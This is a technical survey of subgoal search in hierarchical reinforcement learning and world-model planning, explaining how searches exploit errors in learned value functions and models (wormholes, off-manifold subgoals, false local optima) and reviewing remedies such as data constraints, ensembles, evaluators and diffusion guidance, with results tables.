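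In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a subgoal search to an existing world model without changing the model. They tested it mainly on PushT, where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block into a target position. The search runs over macro-actions, which are vectors of 32 numbers that each summarize a stretch of movement. A high-level model predicts the state each macro-action leads to. The cross-entropy method keeps the macro-actions whose predicted end point is closest to the goal, and the first predicted state becomes the subgoal.

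Subgoals should help most when the goal is far away. With a free search, they made things worse at every distance:

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgoals | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Subgoals from a free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Subgoals from a search near recorded behavior | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |

To locate the problem, the researchers first replaced the planned subgoals with real future states from recordings. Success at 50 steps was then 73.3%, so the low-level planner could follow good subgoals. They next compared the high-level model's predictions with the recorded states at two points. With the recorded macro-actions as input, the mean squared error was 0.081 at the first point and 0.216 at the second. With macro-actions chosen by the search, it was 0.347 and 0.011. The search scored only the final prediction, and it found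 a plan that seemed to end about 20 times closer to the target than the recorded one. But the error at the intermediate state, which the agent would be told to reach, was over four times as large.

A subgoal far from the recorded state can still be good, since there may be more than one good route. But the decoded subgoals also looked smeared, and when the agent aimed at them, it reached states that matched them poorly. The researchers trained this decoder only for inspection, so some of the smearing could come from decoding unfamiliar vectors.

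Their remedy was to start the search from macro-actions computed from training recordings and allow only small changes. The last row of the table shows the results. Planning the subgoals once and then following them in order raised success at 50 steps to 64.0%, but at 75 steps success was only 22.0%. On a second task, moving a cube, the restricted search made little difference.

In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) show that a planner that optimizes state vectors by gradient can find states for which the model's predictions are wrong. They took states far from the goal and moved each one a tiny step in the direction that reduced the model's predicted distance to the goal. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in a single step by doing nothing. This happened for both familiar and unfamiliar starting states.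 The researchers compare this to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong label.

They also prove that changing the loss cannot entirely avoid the problem, because any differentiable loss that is lowest only for plans that obey the model's dynamics must depend on the model's gradient with respect to states, which the search exploits. Their planner therefore gives up the guarantee that only such plans minimize the loss. It ignores this gradient for most updates and occasionally recomputes the states by running the model forward from the start. On a 40-step version of PushT, ignoring the gradient raised success from 46.6% to 59.0%. They measured success inside the learned model, however, so these figures don't measure how well the plans would work in the real environment.

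In *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) build the constraint into the space being searched, much as LEAP does. Their high-level model is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a realistic state the agent could reach within a set number of steps, and the planner searches over that noise. In theory every noise vector gives a reachable state, but they found that an unrestricted search could pick vectors that led to unrealistic jumps, so they penalized any entry larger than 2 in absolute value. Only about 5% of the entries in ordinary noise are that large, so unlike LEAP's penalty, this one hardly affects typical vectors. The penalty consistently raised success rates. On PushT with random goals, the full planner succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 21% for a planner with no subgoals.

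Some latent searches can work with only a weak constraint. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses the same kind of macro-action search as Caselli and colleagues, but limits it only to the range of values typical of training. Its method raised success on PushT at 75 steps from 17% to 61%. With a real robot arm, it picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 70% of trials, while the same system without subgoals always failed. Caselli and colleagues note that this work used a larger model, and they do not take their own failures as evidence against subgoal search in general.

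*Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) improved on that search. It kept the trained models but replaced the high-level search with a small network, trained to produce intermediate states like those in recordings and end points near the goal. Success rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four tasks and stayed level on the fourth, and choosing subgoals took less than a hundredth of the time. Because the network both optimizes less at decision time and stays closer to the data, the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed to the higher success rates.

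### Whether more optimization makes plans worse

Despite these failures, optimizing harder can improve a planner's results. In LEAP's comparison of optimizers within the latent space, the higher-scoring plans also worked better. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that drawing more samples per round raised success.

Some of the most informative tests come from planners that search over actions. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tracked the predicted and true distances to the goal during optimization in a maze. Gradient descent reduced the predicted distance but not the true one, while the cross-entropy method reduced both together, with almost no gap between them. The search method therefore matters as well as the amount of search. Gradients may lead more directly than random sampling to the inputs where a network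 is most wrong. When the researchers retrained the model on small perturbations chosen to maximize its errors, gradient planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, offer a way to tell when more search will help. For each failed plan, they score a solution known to work with the planner's model. If the known solution scores better than every plan the search tried, the search missed it. If it scores worse, the model is ranking a bad plan above a good one. On PushT, most failures were missed solutions. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the model misranked the plans in all 67 failures of one planner.

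With a search four times larger, this planner went from 62 to 70 successes out of 96 on PushT. On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. A second model's successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Differences between tasks explain only part of the contrast. When the researchers kept PushT the same and stored one model's weights with less precision, the share of failures due to wrong scores rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. On Metaworld, they also let the model choose from increasingly large random subsets of the same recorded movements. Having more options raised success from 47% to 63% on tasks where the model ranked them well, but lowered it from 42% to 32% on tasks where it ranked them badly.

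The same check could show why LEAP's pixel search failed. It would compare the score of a chain of real images that leads around the wall with the score of the meaningless chain the planner chose. If the real chain scored better, a stronger pixel search might have found it. If the meaningless chain scored better, a stronger search would only have found worse images.

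## Searching over states the agent has visited

Restricting subgoals to recorded states rules out meaningless images and positions inside walls. But the predicted distance between two recorded states can still be wrong. For example, the network that counts columns plus rows predicts that G is two steps from S, when it is six steps away.

### False short edges

*Search on the Replay Buffer* runs the shortest-path search described earlier over the replay buffer, the agent's memory of past observations. Most experiments used 1,000 observations. The planner keeps only connections predicted to take fewer than three steps, and gives the policy the first state on the shortest path as a subgoal. If there is no path, the policy pursues the final goal directly.

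The three-step limit applies to predicted lengths. An accurate prediction of six steps from S to G would remove that edge, but the false prediction of two steps keeps it, so the planner finds a path through the wall. Eysenbach and colleagues call such an edge a wormhole, because the agent would have to teleport to follow it.

Shortest-path search favors wormholes for the same reason that a search over goals favors overrated ones. It minimizes the sum of predicted lengths, so it favors edges whose lengths the network underestimates. With 1,000 observations there are 999,000 ordered pairs, so if one pair in 100,000 has a false short edge, the graph contains about ten such edges. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away, and a false two-step edge begins three steps from the agent and ends three steps from the goal. The path through that edge has a predicted length of eight, so the search chooses it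 over every real route.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the planner in simulated houses, where the agent sees a panoramic image of its surroundings and an image of the goal. The agent succeeds if it gets within a meter of the goal in 100 steps. The planner succeeded about 90% of the time, even for goals 20 steps away, while the success rates of all the earlier methods they tried fell quickly with distance. In 22 houses the agent had not seen in training, the planner reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away, but only 40% of those 20 steps away.

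Much of the planner's advantage seems to come from the accuracy of its distances. The second-best method, Semi-Parametric Topological Memory, also searches a graph of past observations. When the researchers used that method's policy in their planner, the results did not change. But their predicted distances were better at identifying which pairs of states the policy could travel between, scoring 22% higher on a standard measure of this ability.

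### Ensembles and other checks on distances

When the agent loses one point per step, an unreachable goal has a value of minus infinity, which an ordinary network cannot output. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore used distributional reinforcement learning. Their network assigns a probability to each possible number of steps to the goal, up to a maximum, and to one final category for all longer distances. A variant without distributional reinforcement learning did worse than a random policy.

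They also checked the distances with an ensemble of three value networks, trained on the same data but with separate weights. The planner takes either the average or the longest of the three predicted distances, and both worked about equally well. The average can be enough to offset one network's error. For example, if two states are 20 steps apart and one network predicts 2 steps while the other two predict 20, the average is 14, far above the limit of three steps.

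This protection depends on the networks making different mistakes. If all three networks wrongly predict 2 steps, both the average and the longest distance are 2. When the researchers had the networks share their image-processing layers to speed up training, the errors became highly correlated and the wormholes returned.

The paper calls ensembles "crucial" for graph search on image-based tasks when describing the method, but calls their contribution moderate in the caption to the results. The measured gain was 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away, which fits the caption better. Even a single network with distributional learning produced a usable graph.

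The limit on edge length also needed tuning. If it is too low, the graph breaks into pieces and the search finds no path. If it is too high, the planner accepts more edges whose lengths the network has underestimated. Opryshko and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty. Edges with a predicted length x below a threshold τ keep that length, and longer ones cost

x · 1000^(x/τ).

With τ = 24, an edge of 23 steps has weight 23 and an edge of 24 steps has weight 24,000. The planner therefore chooses even a very long chain of short edges over a single long one, but it can still use long edges if nothing else connects the start to the goal. In tests on tasks that require joining pieces of different recordings, the penalty worked much better than unmodified distances. A hard limit failed on these tasks because noisy distance estimates often disconnected the graph.

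This planner needs no ensemble. On the largest maze with a point-like agent and short recordings, it raised the success rate of the hierarchical agent HIQL from 0% to 80.9%. With a simulated humanoid, the rate rose from 4.4% to 78.1%.

The researchers attribute these gains to value functions that are consistent over short distances. They measured how much predicted distances violate the triangle inequality, meaning how much the predicted distance between two states exceeds the predicted total through a third. Across all triplets of states, the average violation was 575 to 588 steps, depending on the agent. Among triplets whose three predicted distances were all below the threshold, the average was 0.002 to 3.1 steps.

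The second measurement can miss wormholes, however. If a false short edge connects two distant regions, a third state near one end will often have a long predicted distance from the other end, so the triplet is left out of the average. Distances can also be consistent but wrong, as with straight-line distance between body positions, which obeys the triangle inequality but ignores walls. It still worked about as well as the value function in the same point-agent maze (83.0%) and somewhat worse with the humanoid (72.6%), so much of the benefit may come from keeping the hops short.

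Opryshko and colleagues found that runs failed mainly because the policy got stuck or overshot on a short hop. Few of the planned paths were infeasible. But restricting subgoals to recorded states limits the planner when the recordings lack useful intermediate states. On four robot-arm tasks, the planner improved performance by at most two percentage points. The longest hop on its paths there covered about half the predicted distance to the goal, compared with 4 to 22% in the mazes.

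### When the maximum is part of training

A wormhole in a value function that is no longer being trained affects only the plans that use it, but the error can spread further if the search also supplies training targets. Eysenbach and colleagues tried replacing the distance in the training target with the length of the shortest path found by search, whenever that length was smaller. Learning slowed down and sometimes did not converge. They suspect that the change reduced errors in absolute distances but not in the comparison between actions, and may even have made that comparison worse. Taking the smaller estimate would also copy any wormhole into the targets.

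*Transitive RL* builds on a similar update, which sets V(s, g) to the largest product V(s, w) · V(w, g) over subgoals w. The update fixes the value at 1 if s is the goal and at γ if the goal is one action away.

When an environment has no randomness and is small enough for a table to hold every value, repeating this update from initial values of zero gives the exact optimal values. The update is also fast in principle, because each round can join two routes of equal length into one twice as long. Values for a 1,000-step route can therefore emerge after about ten rounds, whereas ordinary value learning passes information back one step at a time.

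When a neural network estimates the values, the maximum picks out any subgoal whose value is too high, and the result becomes a training target for other pairs. Suppose the network assigns the trip from S to G a value of 0.81, as if it took two steps, when the true value is 0.53. The bottom left corner is one step from S, so the update raises its value for reaching G to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, although the true value is 0.48. The error then spreads to other pairs on opposite sides of the wall.

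Even small errors can build up in this way. Suppose each maximum makes the chosen route look half a step too short. A two-step route then looks 0.5 steps too short. A four-step route inherits that error from both halves and adds its own, for a total of 1.5. After ten doublings, a route of 1,024 steps looks 511.5 steps too short. The error grows almost in proportion to the length of the route, even though the number of rounds is small.

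*Transitive RL* makes two changes to limit this. It considers only subgoals w that lie between s and g on the same recorded trajectory, so the agent that produced the recording traveled from s to w and then to g. It also replaces the strict maximum with a soft one, called an expectile. The penalty for a prediction has a weight of 0.7 if the prediction is below the target and 0.3 if it is above. If two subgoals give targets of 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, the network learns 0.54, which is above the average but below the maximum.

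The researchers compared the method with two earlier approaches that use the same inequality. TDP takes a strict maximum over states sampled from the whole dataset. COE trains a second network to generate the best subgoal, so it searches over the goal input during training. The table shows average success rates in percent. The Monte Carlo column gives results for a simpler method that learns directly from the number of steps between two states in a recording, without taking a maximum.

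| Task | TDP | COE | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanoidmaze-giant (walk a humanoid through a large maze) | 2 | 2 | 79 | 79 |
| puzzle-4x5 (press buttons with a robot arm to solve a light puzzle) | 0 | 0 | 47 | 97 |
| puzzle-4x6 (a larger version) | 0 | 0 | 37 | 51 |

The large contrast with TDP and COE does not show that overestimation caused their failures. TDP compared only eight sampled subgoals at a time in these tasks, so it had fewer chances to pick up a large error than a maximum over the whole dataset would. Eight random states from a huge dataset will also rarely include one on a good route, which could make the targets too low. TDP had an extra training term that pushed randomly paired states toward a distance of 1,000 steps, and COE depended on how well its generator learned. *Transitive RL* also took all its training goals from later in the same trajectory,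 while the settings for TDP and COE drew 30% of theirs at random from the dataset.

A closer comparison changed only the source of the method's subgoals, and choosing them at random substantially lowered performance. The researchers explain that a random state is rarely a useful subgoal, so the method would need a more aggressive maximum to find the good ones, which makes training unstable. This result supports restricting subgoals to recorded routes, but it doesn't separate the effect of exploited errors from that of unhelpful candidates. The tie with Monte Carlo in the humanoid maze also shows that a method can do well there without maximizing over subgoals.

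Jeon and Lee test the effect of the maximum more cleanly. Their method learns short segments of a recording before the longer ones that contain them. When they replaced its fixed midpoints with a maximum over subgoals, average success on ten standard environments fell from 68% to 62%. Removing the ordered learning of segments lowered it to 39%. The maximum therefore hurt performance, but learning long distances from unfinished estimates of short ones hurt it more. In a separate environment where they could compute the correct values, their method's long-range error stayed nearly flat as tasks grew from 256 to 2,048 steps, while the error of a version of *Transitive RL* rose quickly.

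Staying on recorded trajectories has drawbacks too. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, note that a pair of states never receives a training target if no single trajectory visits both in the right order. The network's output for that pair then depends entirely on how it generalizes from other pairs, much as it does for an off-manifold goal. On five tasks whose recordings contain only short pieces of the route, *Transitive RL* averaged 9.8%, while their method, which also trains on goals from the whole dataset, averaged 35.2%.

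They also prove that the update overestimates values when the environment is random, even with unlimited data. In their example, one action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The goal is one step from A and ten steps from B. Because the recordings contain transitions to A, the update treats reaching A as something the agent can choose and computes a distance of two steps. With γ = 0.99, this gives a value of 0.980, while the true value is 0.938. The false shortcut comes from the update rule, so all the networks in an ensemble trained with that rule would share this error. Chowdhury and colleagues correct the overestimate by adding a target that averages over the possible next states.

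### False peaks in the value landscape

Wrong values can also trap an agent whose goal is fixed. Many agents act by moving to whichever nearby state has the highest value for reaching the goal. This works only if the values keep rising along some route. The maze shows how they can fail to do so:

```
True steps to G       Columns plus rows
5  4  3  2  3         5  4  3  2  3
6  5  #  1  2         4  3  #  1  2
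7  6  #  0  1         3  2  #  0  1
```

On the left, every square except G has a neighbor closer to G. On the right, the predicted distance is 2 at S and 3 at both its open neighbors, so an agent that follows these predictions stays at S. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, call such a point a local optimum of the value function. It has a higher value than every other state the agent can reach in one step, but a better state exists elsewhere.

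A correct goal-conditioned value function provably has no local optima. If the agent can reach the goal but has not done so yet, the value of its state is at most the discount factor γ times the value of the best next state. Since γ is below 1, that next state must have a higher value. Any local optimum in a learned value function is therefore an error in the network. An ordinary reward function can have local optima, because an agent may have to pass through low-reward states to reach high-reward ones.

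The depth of a local optimum determines how far ahead a planner must look to escape it. From S, the first square with a predicted distance below 2 is five steps away, on the other side of the wall, so a planner must consider sequences of at least five actions to find it. Bagatella and Martius found that planning with a learned model usually beat a policy network that was trained on the same values and in effect looks only one step ahead.

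To test whether these errors affect performance, they trained 30 value functions in each of four simulated environments and had a planner look 15 steps ahead. They then estimated how many of the visited states were local optima too deep for the planner to escape. The typical successful run contained none in three environments, and no more than the typical failed run in all four. The difference was clearest in a large maze and faded in a task that needed only short plans. The estimates rely on sampled states and are noisy.

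To correct value errors beyond the planner's horizon, one method builds a graph of recorded states and replaces each long-range value with the product of the short-range values along the shortest path. The planner then uses the corrected value directly, without giving subgoals to a policy. This greatly raised success in the maze and in a task that requires pressing buttons in order. But a graph can introduce its own errors, and sampling recorded states uniformly gave much worse results on these long tasks than favoring rarely visited areas.

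Planners that search through latent world models can fall into similar traps, even without a learned value function. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Escaping Latent Traps by Remembering* that, for a planner with no memory of past states, the chance of escape does not grow with the time spent in the trap. A larger search only examines the same misleading landscape in more detail. They address this by storing the states the agent has visited during the current attempt and penalizing plans that end near them.

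The memory raised one model's success rate in a four-room maze from 41.3% to 62.7%. In seven of eight combinations of model and task, it matched or beat a search with four times as many samples, while using at most 1.5 times the original compute. Success also rose from 40.0% to 54.7% on PushT, which has no walls to create dead ends, so escaping dead ends cannot be the only reason the memory helps.

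## Keeping the search to goals the agent can reach

A planner that generates its own subgoals can use states missing from the recorded data, unlike one that picks subgoals from the recordings, but it needs another way to avoid goals the agent cannot reach. Researchers have tried keeping generated subgoals close to the data, checking them with a second network, and generating them without comparing predicted values.

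### Staying near the data

Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021), in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, train a network to propose a subgoal halfway between the agent and its final goal. The agent's reward is −1 per step, so the size of the predicted value, |V|, estimates the number of steps between two states. The cost of a subgoal w is the longer of the two legs it creates:

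C(w) = max(|V(s, w)|, |V(w, g)|).

In the maze, the gap has a cost of 3 because it is three steps from both S and G. Every other square has a cost of at least 4.

The researchers warn that simply minimizing this cost can produce "unfeasible robot poses, unrealistic images, or other adversarial states". The value function places such states close to both the agent and the goal, although the agent cannot reach them.

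They therefore limit how far the proposals can depart from p(w), the distribution of states the agent has visited. Let π(w) be the probability of proposing w, and let the advantage A(w) be the amount by which w's cost is below the average cost of the network's current proposals. The aim is to find the π with the highest average advantage whose KL divergence from p is at most some limit ε. The derivation goes as follows:

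1. Charge a price λ for each unit of divergence, and use a second multiplier η to make the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximize is then the sum over all w of π(w) · A(w) − λ · π(w) · log(π(w)/p(w)) + η · π(w).
2. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(w) is zero, so A(w) − λ · log(π(w)/p(w)) − λ + η = 0.
3. Solve for π(w). Since λ and η are the same for every w, the terms that contain only them scale all the probabilities by a common factor.

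The result is

π(w) = p(w) · exp(A(w)/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most probable subgoal is the one that maximizes A(w) + λ · log p(w), which is the same kind of trade-off as LEAP's penalty on unlikely vectors.

The divergence weight λ acts as a temperature. When it is high, the proposals resemble states drawn at random from those the agent has visited. As it falls toward zero, the probability concentrates on the subgoal with the lowest predicted cost, as it would with no limit on divergence. If the agent has visited all 13 squares of the maze equally often and the predicted costs are exact, the network should propose the gap 10% of the time at λ = 10, 40% at λ = 1 and 99.99% at λ = 0.1.

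A low temperature also favors goals whose cost the value function underestimates. Suppose p is a smooth density fitted to the data, so it is never exactly zero. Suppose also that p gives a meaningless image a millionth of the gap's density, and the value function wrongly gives that image a cost of 0. At λ = 1, the image is about 50,000 times less likely than the gap. At λ = 0.1, it is about 10 million times more likely. The two are equally likely at a λ of about 0.22.

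Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid this by never fitting a density. They draw candidate subgoals at random from the agent's memory and train the network to imitate them, with weights proportional to exp(A(w)/λ). A state the agent has never visited is never a candidate, however low its predicted cost. With their temperature of λ = 0.1, a difference of 1 in predicted cost changes a candidate's weight by a factor of about 22,000. Most of the protection must therefore come from using real states as candidates, since the penalty itself lets the weights concentrate heavily on a few of them.

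The trained network can still propose a state that was not among the candidates. Its output distribution has a single peak, so if two equally good subgoals lie on opposite sides of a wall, the peak can land inside the wall.

The researchers tested the constraint with a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. They compared the proposed subgoals with the midpoints of routes planned with full knowledge of the walls. With the constraint, the proposals moved toward these midpoints during training. Without it, they ended up far from the midpoints, and the robot failed to learn the hardest trips. The comparison used only horizontal positions, so it does not show whether the bad proposals were impossible poses or valid states in the wrong place.

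A bad subgoal does less harm here than in a planner such as LEAP, because the agent never pursues it. The method uses subgoals only during training, to encourage the policy to act toward a distant goal as it would toward a nearer subgoal. In four mazes, it learned much faster than LEAP and often needed fewer than 500,000 steps of experience.

### Taking the current state into account

The distribution p(w) covers everywhere the agent has been, including places it can no longer reach. A conditional subgoal generator narrows this to states that tend to follow the current one. In *Planning to Practice* (Fang, Yin et al., 2022), the generator takes the current state and a random vector of eight numbers, and outputs a state that could plausibly come 15, 30 or 60 steps later, depending on which of three versions the planner uses. The planner produces a chain of subgoals by feeding each output back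 in as the next starting point.

The planner searches over the random vectors for a chain of subgoals that ends close to the final goal. It scores each chain on that closeness, the predicted value of each link, and the probability of each vector under the prior. It first picks subgoals that are far apart, then fills in the stretches between them.

The experiments used a robot arm at a table with a drawer and two loose objects. The robot's recordings showed single skills, such as opening the drawer or pushing an object. The test tasks required several skills in the right order, such as moving a can out of the way before opening the drawer it blocked. On the real robot, the policy never succeeded when it received only an image of the final goal. With planned subgoals, the same policy succeeded in 12.5%, 75% and 25% of attempts on three tasks.

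LEAP did badly in this setting. Its prior covers all states at once, and most of the subgoals it found were noisy images with duplicated robot arms and objects. A search over learned vectors can therefore leave the manifold of valid states when the scene is more complicated than a disc in a room. Fang and colleagues attribute the bad images to the prior's lack of information about the current state. Their planner also differed from LEAP in other ways, including its coarse-to-fine search and reuse of earlier plans, so the comparison can't show that the missing information was the cause.

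### Rejecting infeasible goals

Generators make mistakes even when they are given the current state. Zhao and colleagues studied these mistakes in a grid game small enough for a program to compute exactly which states are reachable. The agent must find a sword and a shield among lava traps and then attack a monster. The episode ends if the agent steps into lava or approaches the monster without both items. The agent can't drop an item after picking it up.

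A generated goal in this game is one of the following:

- a state that the agent can reach from where it is
- an off-manifold goal, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it
- a valid state that is out of reach, such as one without the sword when the agent already has the sword.

A filter that checks only whether a goal resembles real states will accept an out-of-reach state, because nothing in the picture is wrong.

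About 3% of the generated goals were off-manifold, and about 5% were valid but out of reach. These rates depended on how the generator was trained. It produced fewer out-of-reach goals when its training examples paired each state only with later states from the same episode, rather than also with earlier states or states from other episodes.

Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which includes this work, concludes that most planning agents use the goals they generate without checking them. It proposes checking them with a second network, called the evaluator. Like the distance network of Eysenbach and colleagues, the evaluator assigns a probability to each number of steps the agent might take to reach the goal. It has a separate category for each number from 1 to 15 and a final one for 16 or more.

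The evaluator learns from recorded steps. When the agent has moved from s to s′, the training target for the arrival time from s is:

- 1, if s′ matches the goal
- infinity, if the episode ends at s′ without a match
- 1 plus the predicted arrival time from s′, in all other cases.

An infeasible goal never produces a match, so its predicted arrival time keeps growing. If the untrained evaluator predicts that the agent will reach an impossible goal in one step from anywhere, it will predict two steps after one round of updates, and after 15 rounds all the probability will be in the final category. The probabilities for the first few categories add up to the chance of arriving within a time limit, so planners with different time limits can use the same evaluator.

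This works only if infeasible goals appear in the training data, and the usual form of hindsight relabeling supplies few or none. The researchers therefore took only half of the goals from the same episode. A quarter came from other episodes on the same map. For example, if the agent picked up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, pairing a state from the first episode with a goal from the second teaches the evaluator that an agent with only a sword cannot get to a state with only a shield. The remaining quarter came from the generator, so the evaluator trained on the same kinds of mistakes that the planner would encounter.

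With a fixed amount of training, adding the extra goals means the evaluator trains on fewer nearby, reachable goals, which matter most for choosing the next subgoal. Running the generator during training also takes computing time.

### What the evaluator changed

The researchers attached the evaluator to three agents and ran each variant 20 times. The two agents that plan as they act were trained on 50 maps, then tested on new maps with four different densities of lava. They started each new map without either item and as far from the monster as possible.

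Skipper, the first of these agents, generates candidate states and links them into a graph. It estimates the reward and discount along each link and picks the next subgoal from the best path. The evaluator made Skipper's estimates more accurate for off-manifold and out-of-reach goals. Skipper then aimed at such goals less often and succeeded more often on the new maps.

The best training mixture depended on the game. In the sword-and-shield game, Skipper did best when the evaluator trained on goals from other episodes and on no generated goals, because out-of-reach states were the main problem there. Adding generated goals helped most in a simpler game, where the agent started with both items and only had to walk to a target, so it could not put any state out of reach by picking something up. The researchers made the three-way mixture their default because it is a compromise for when one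 does not know which problem will dominate.

Dyna uses generated states to train its value function rather than to choose subgoals. A learned model predicts the next state after an action, and the agent updates its value function as if the step had really happened. A nonsense state with a high value can then corrupt the values of real states. When the evaluator was added, Dyna discarded any predicted state that the evaluator estimated had less than a 5% chance of being reached in one step. Dyna's values were then closer to the exact ones, and it performed better in both games than it did without the evaluator.

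All of these tests used grids, where a program can check whether a state exactly matches a goal. Continuous states almost never match exactly, so engineers have to decide how close a state must be to the goal to count as reaching it. Zhao and colleagues worked out a version for DreamerV2, an agent that imagines future states as learned vectors, but lacked the computing power to obtain results.

### Whether a search can exploit the evaluator

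The evaluator is a learned network with its own errors. A planner that searches for highly rated goals among those the evaluator accepts will therefore tend to find infeasible goals that were accepted by mistake.

Suppose that 8% of candidate subgoals are infeasible and the evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of those. It would then wrongly accept only one in 1,250 random candidates. But in these experiments LEAP scored 512 chains of up to three subgoals in each of 10 rounds, or up to about 15,000 subgoals per plan. Among 15,000 subgoals, the evaluator would accept about 12 infeasible ones at the same rates. If one of them scored well, the cross-entropy method would draw more candidates like it.

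LEAP tests this concern most directly because the evaluator supplied the distances that the search was trying to minimize. With the broader training data, LEAP chose fewer infeasible subgoals and did better on new maps in both games, especially the simpler one, so the evaluator still helped under a search of this size.

LEAP did worse on longer chains of subgoals. The sword-and-shield game on a 12 × 12 grid requires many subgoals, and LEAP failed so often that the researchers could not analyze the results. They switched to an 8 × 8 grid with at most three subgoals per plan. One reason for the failures is that a single infeasible subgoal makes the whole chain infeasible. If each subgoal has an 8% chance of being infeasible, 22% of chains with three subgoals and 60% of chains with 11 contain at least one infeasible subgoal.

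The failures on the larger grid may mean that a bigger search found more of the evaluator's errors. They may also mean that the search became worse, since the researchers report that extra subgoals made it harder for the cross-entropy method to find good chains. Varying only the number of candidates, with the same evaluator, would help to tell these explanations apart, but the experiments did not include that comparison.

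Training on generated goals is a partial defense because it corrects the evaluator on the generator's typical mistakes. But the goals a search selects are unusual, and random samples from the generator may not include them. Adding the selected goals to the training data would target the evaluator's errors on them more directly, much as Agrawal and colleagues retrained a world model on inputs chosen to maximize its errors.

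### Why distant values mislead

A different remedy is to stop comparing predicted values when choosing subgoals. The argument for this is that value functions are least accurate for distant goals. *HIQL* analyzes this effect in a simple model where an agent stands on a line, T steps to the left of its goal. Each predicted value is the true value multiplied by 1 + σz, where z is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so the typical error is proportional to the distance to the goal.

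To choose a direction, the agent compares the predicted value one step to the right, at distance T − 1, with the one a step to the left, at distance T + 1. The true values differ by 2, however far away the goal is. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of σ√(2(T² + 1)), which grows with T. The chance of choosing the wrong direction is

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. With σ = 0.1, the agent goes the wrong way 8% of the time at a distance of 10 and 44% of the time at a distance of 100, where it does only slightly better than a coin toss.

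Now suppose a manager chooses a subgoal k steps to the right or left, and a worker heads for it. The manager compares states that are 2k steps apart, so the difference in true value is k times as large as before, while the errors are about the same size. The worker needs values only for a goal k steps away, where errors are small. With T = 100 and k = 10, the manager and the worker each make the wrong choice 8% of the time. The agent therefore moves in the wrong direction at most 16% of the time. The exact figure is about 15%, because the agent still moves correctly when both are wrong.

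Two levels reduce the problem but don't remove it. At a distance of 1,000, even with the best spacing, about 32 steps, the agent still moves the wrong way 44% of the time.

In real value functions, neighboring states tend to share errors, which cancel when the states are compared, so an agent without a manager should do better than it does in this model. But the model's manager compares only two subgoals, and one that compared hundreds would be more likely to pick an overestimated one.

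The *HIQL* manager stays close to its data by imitating recorded jumps, which it weights using the same exponential form as Chane-Sane and colleagues. Errors in the value function can still make it favor the wrong jumps.

### Generating subgoals without comparing values

*Diffusion Subgoal Planning* replaces this manager with a generative model that turns random numbers into a subgoal in 20 small steps. The model learned from states that came k steps later in the recordings. The researchers blanked out the final goal in 10% of training examples, so the same network learned two distributions, one of where the recorded behavior tends to go from s and one of where it goes when it later reaches g.

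At decision time, the planner multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a guidance scale ω. At ω = 1, it samples from the ordinary distribution for goal g. Higher values exaggerate whatever distinguishes trips to g from other trips.

No value network takes part in choosing the subgoal, but the guidance contains a value implicitly. By Bayes' rule,

p(w | s, g) / p(w | s) = p(g | s, w) / p(g | s).

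The term p(g | s, w) describes how likely the recorded behavior is to go on to g after passing through w. It is a goal-conditioned value for the policy that made the recordings. In theory, guidance samples subgoals with probability proportional to

p(w | s) · p(g | s, w)^ω.

This has the same structure as the formula from *Imagined Subgoals*, with log p(g | s, w) as the score and 1/ω as the temperature, so increasing the guidance is another way of optimizing harder. Suppose two subgoals are equally common in the recordings, and the agent went on to reach the goal 20% of the time after the first and 5% after the second. The planner picks the first 80% of the time at ω = 1 and 98% of the time at ω = 3. At ω = 10, it favors the first by about a million to one. Guidance magnifies errors in the difference between the two learned predictions just as strongly.

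The researchers varied ω and kept everything else the same. They recorded how many subgoals were valid states, how many were both valid and reached within k steps, and how often the agent completed the task:

| Task | ω | Valid subgoals | Valid and reached | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 1 | 100% | 68.8% | 46.0% |
| | 3 | 100% | 62.1% | 69.2% |
| | 5 | 98.8% | 51.6% | 56.4% |
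| | 10 | 96.9% | 40.6% | 27.0% |
| Robot arm with drawer, window and cube | 1 | 98.0% | 92.4% | 35.6% |
| | 3 | 96.5% | 90.7% | 50.4% |
| | 5 | 94.5% | 86.6% | 62.6% |
| | 10 | 84.4% | 45.3% | 35.2% |

These results show over-optimization in the choice of goals. As guidance increases, success rises and then falls, while the share of subgoals the agent reaches falls throughout. In the maze, off-manifold goals explain little of the decline. At ω = 10, more than half of the subgoals were valid states that the agent did not reach in time. A check for realistic-looking states would have accepted nearly all of them.

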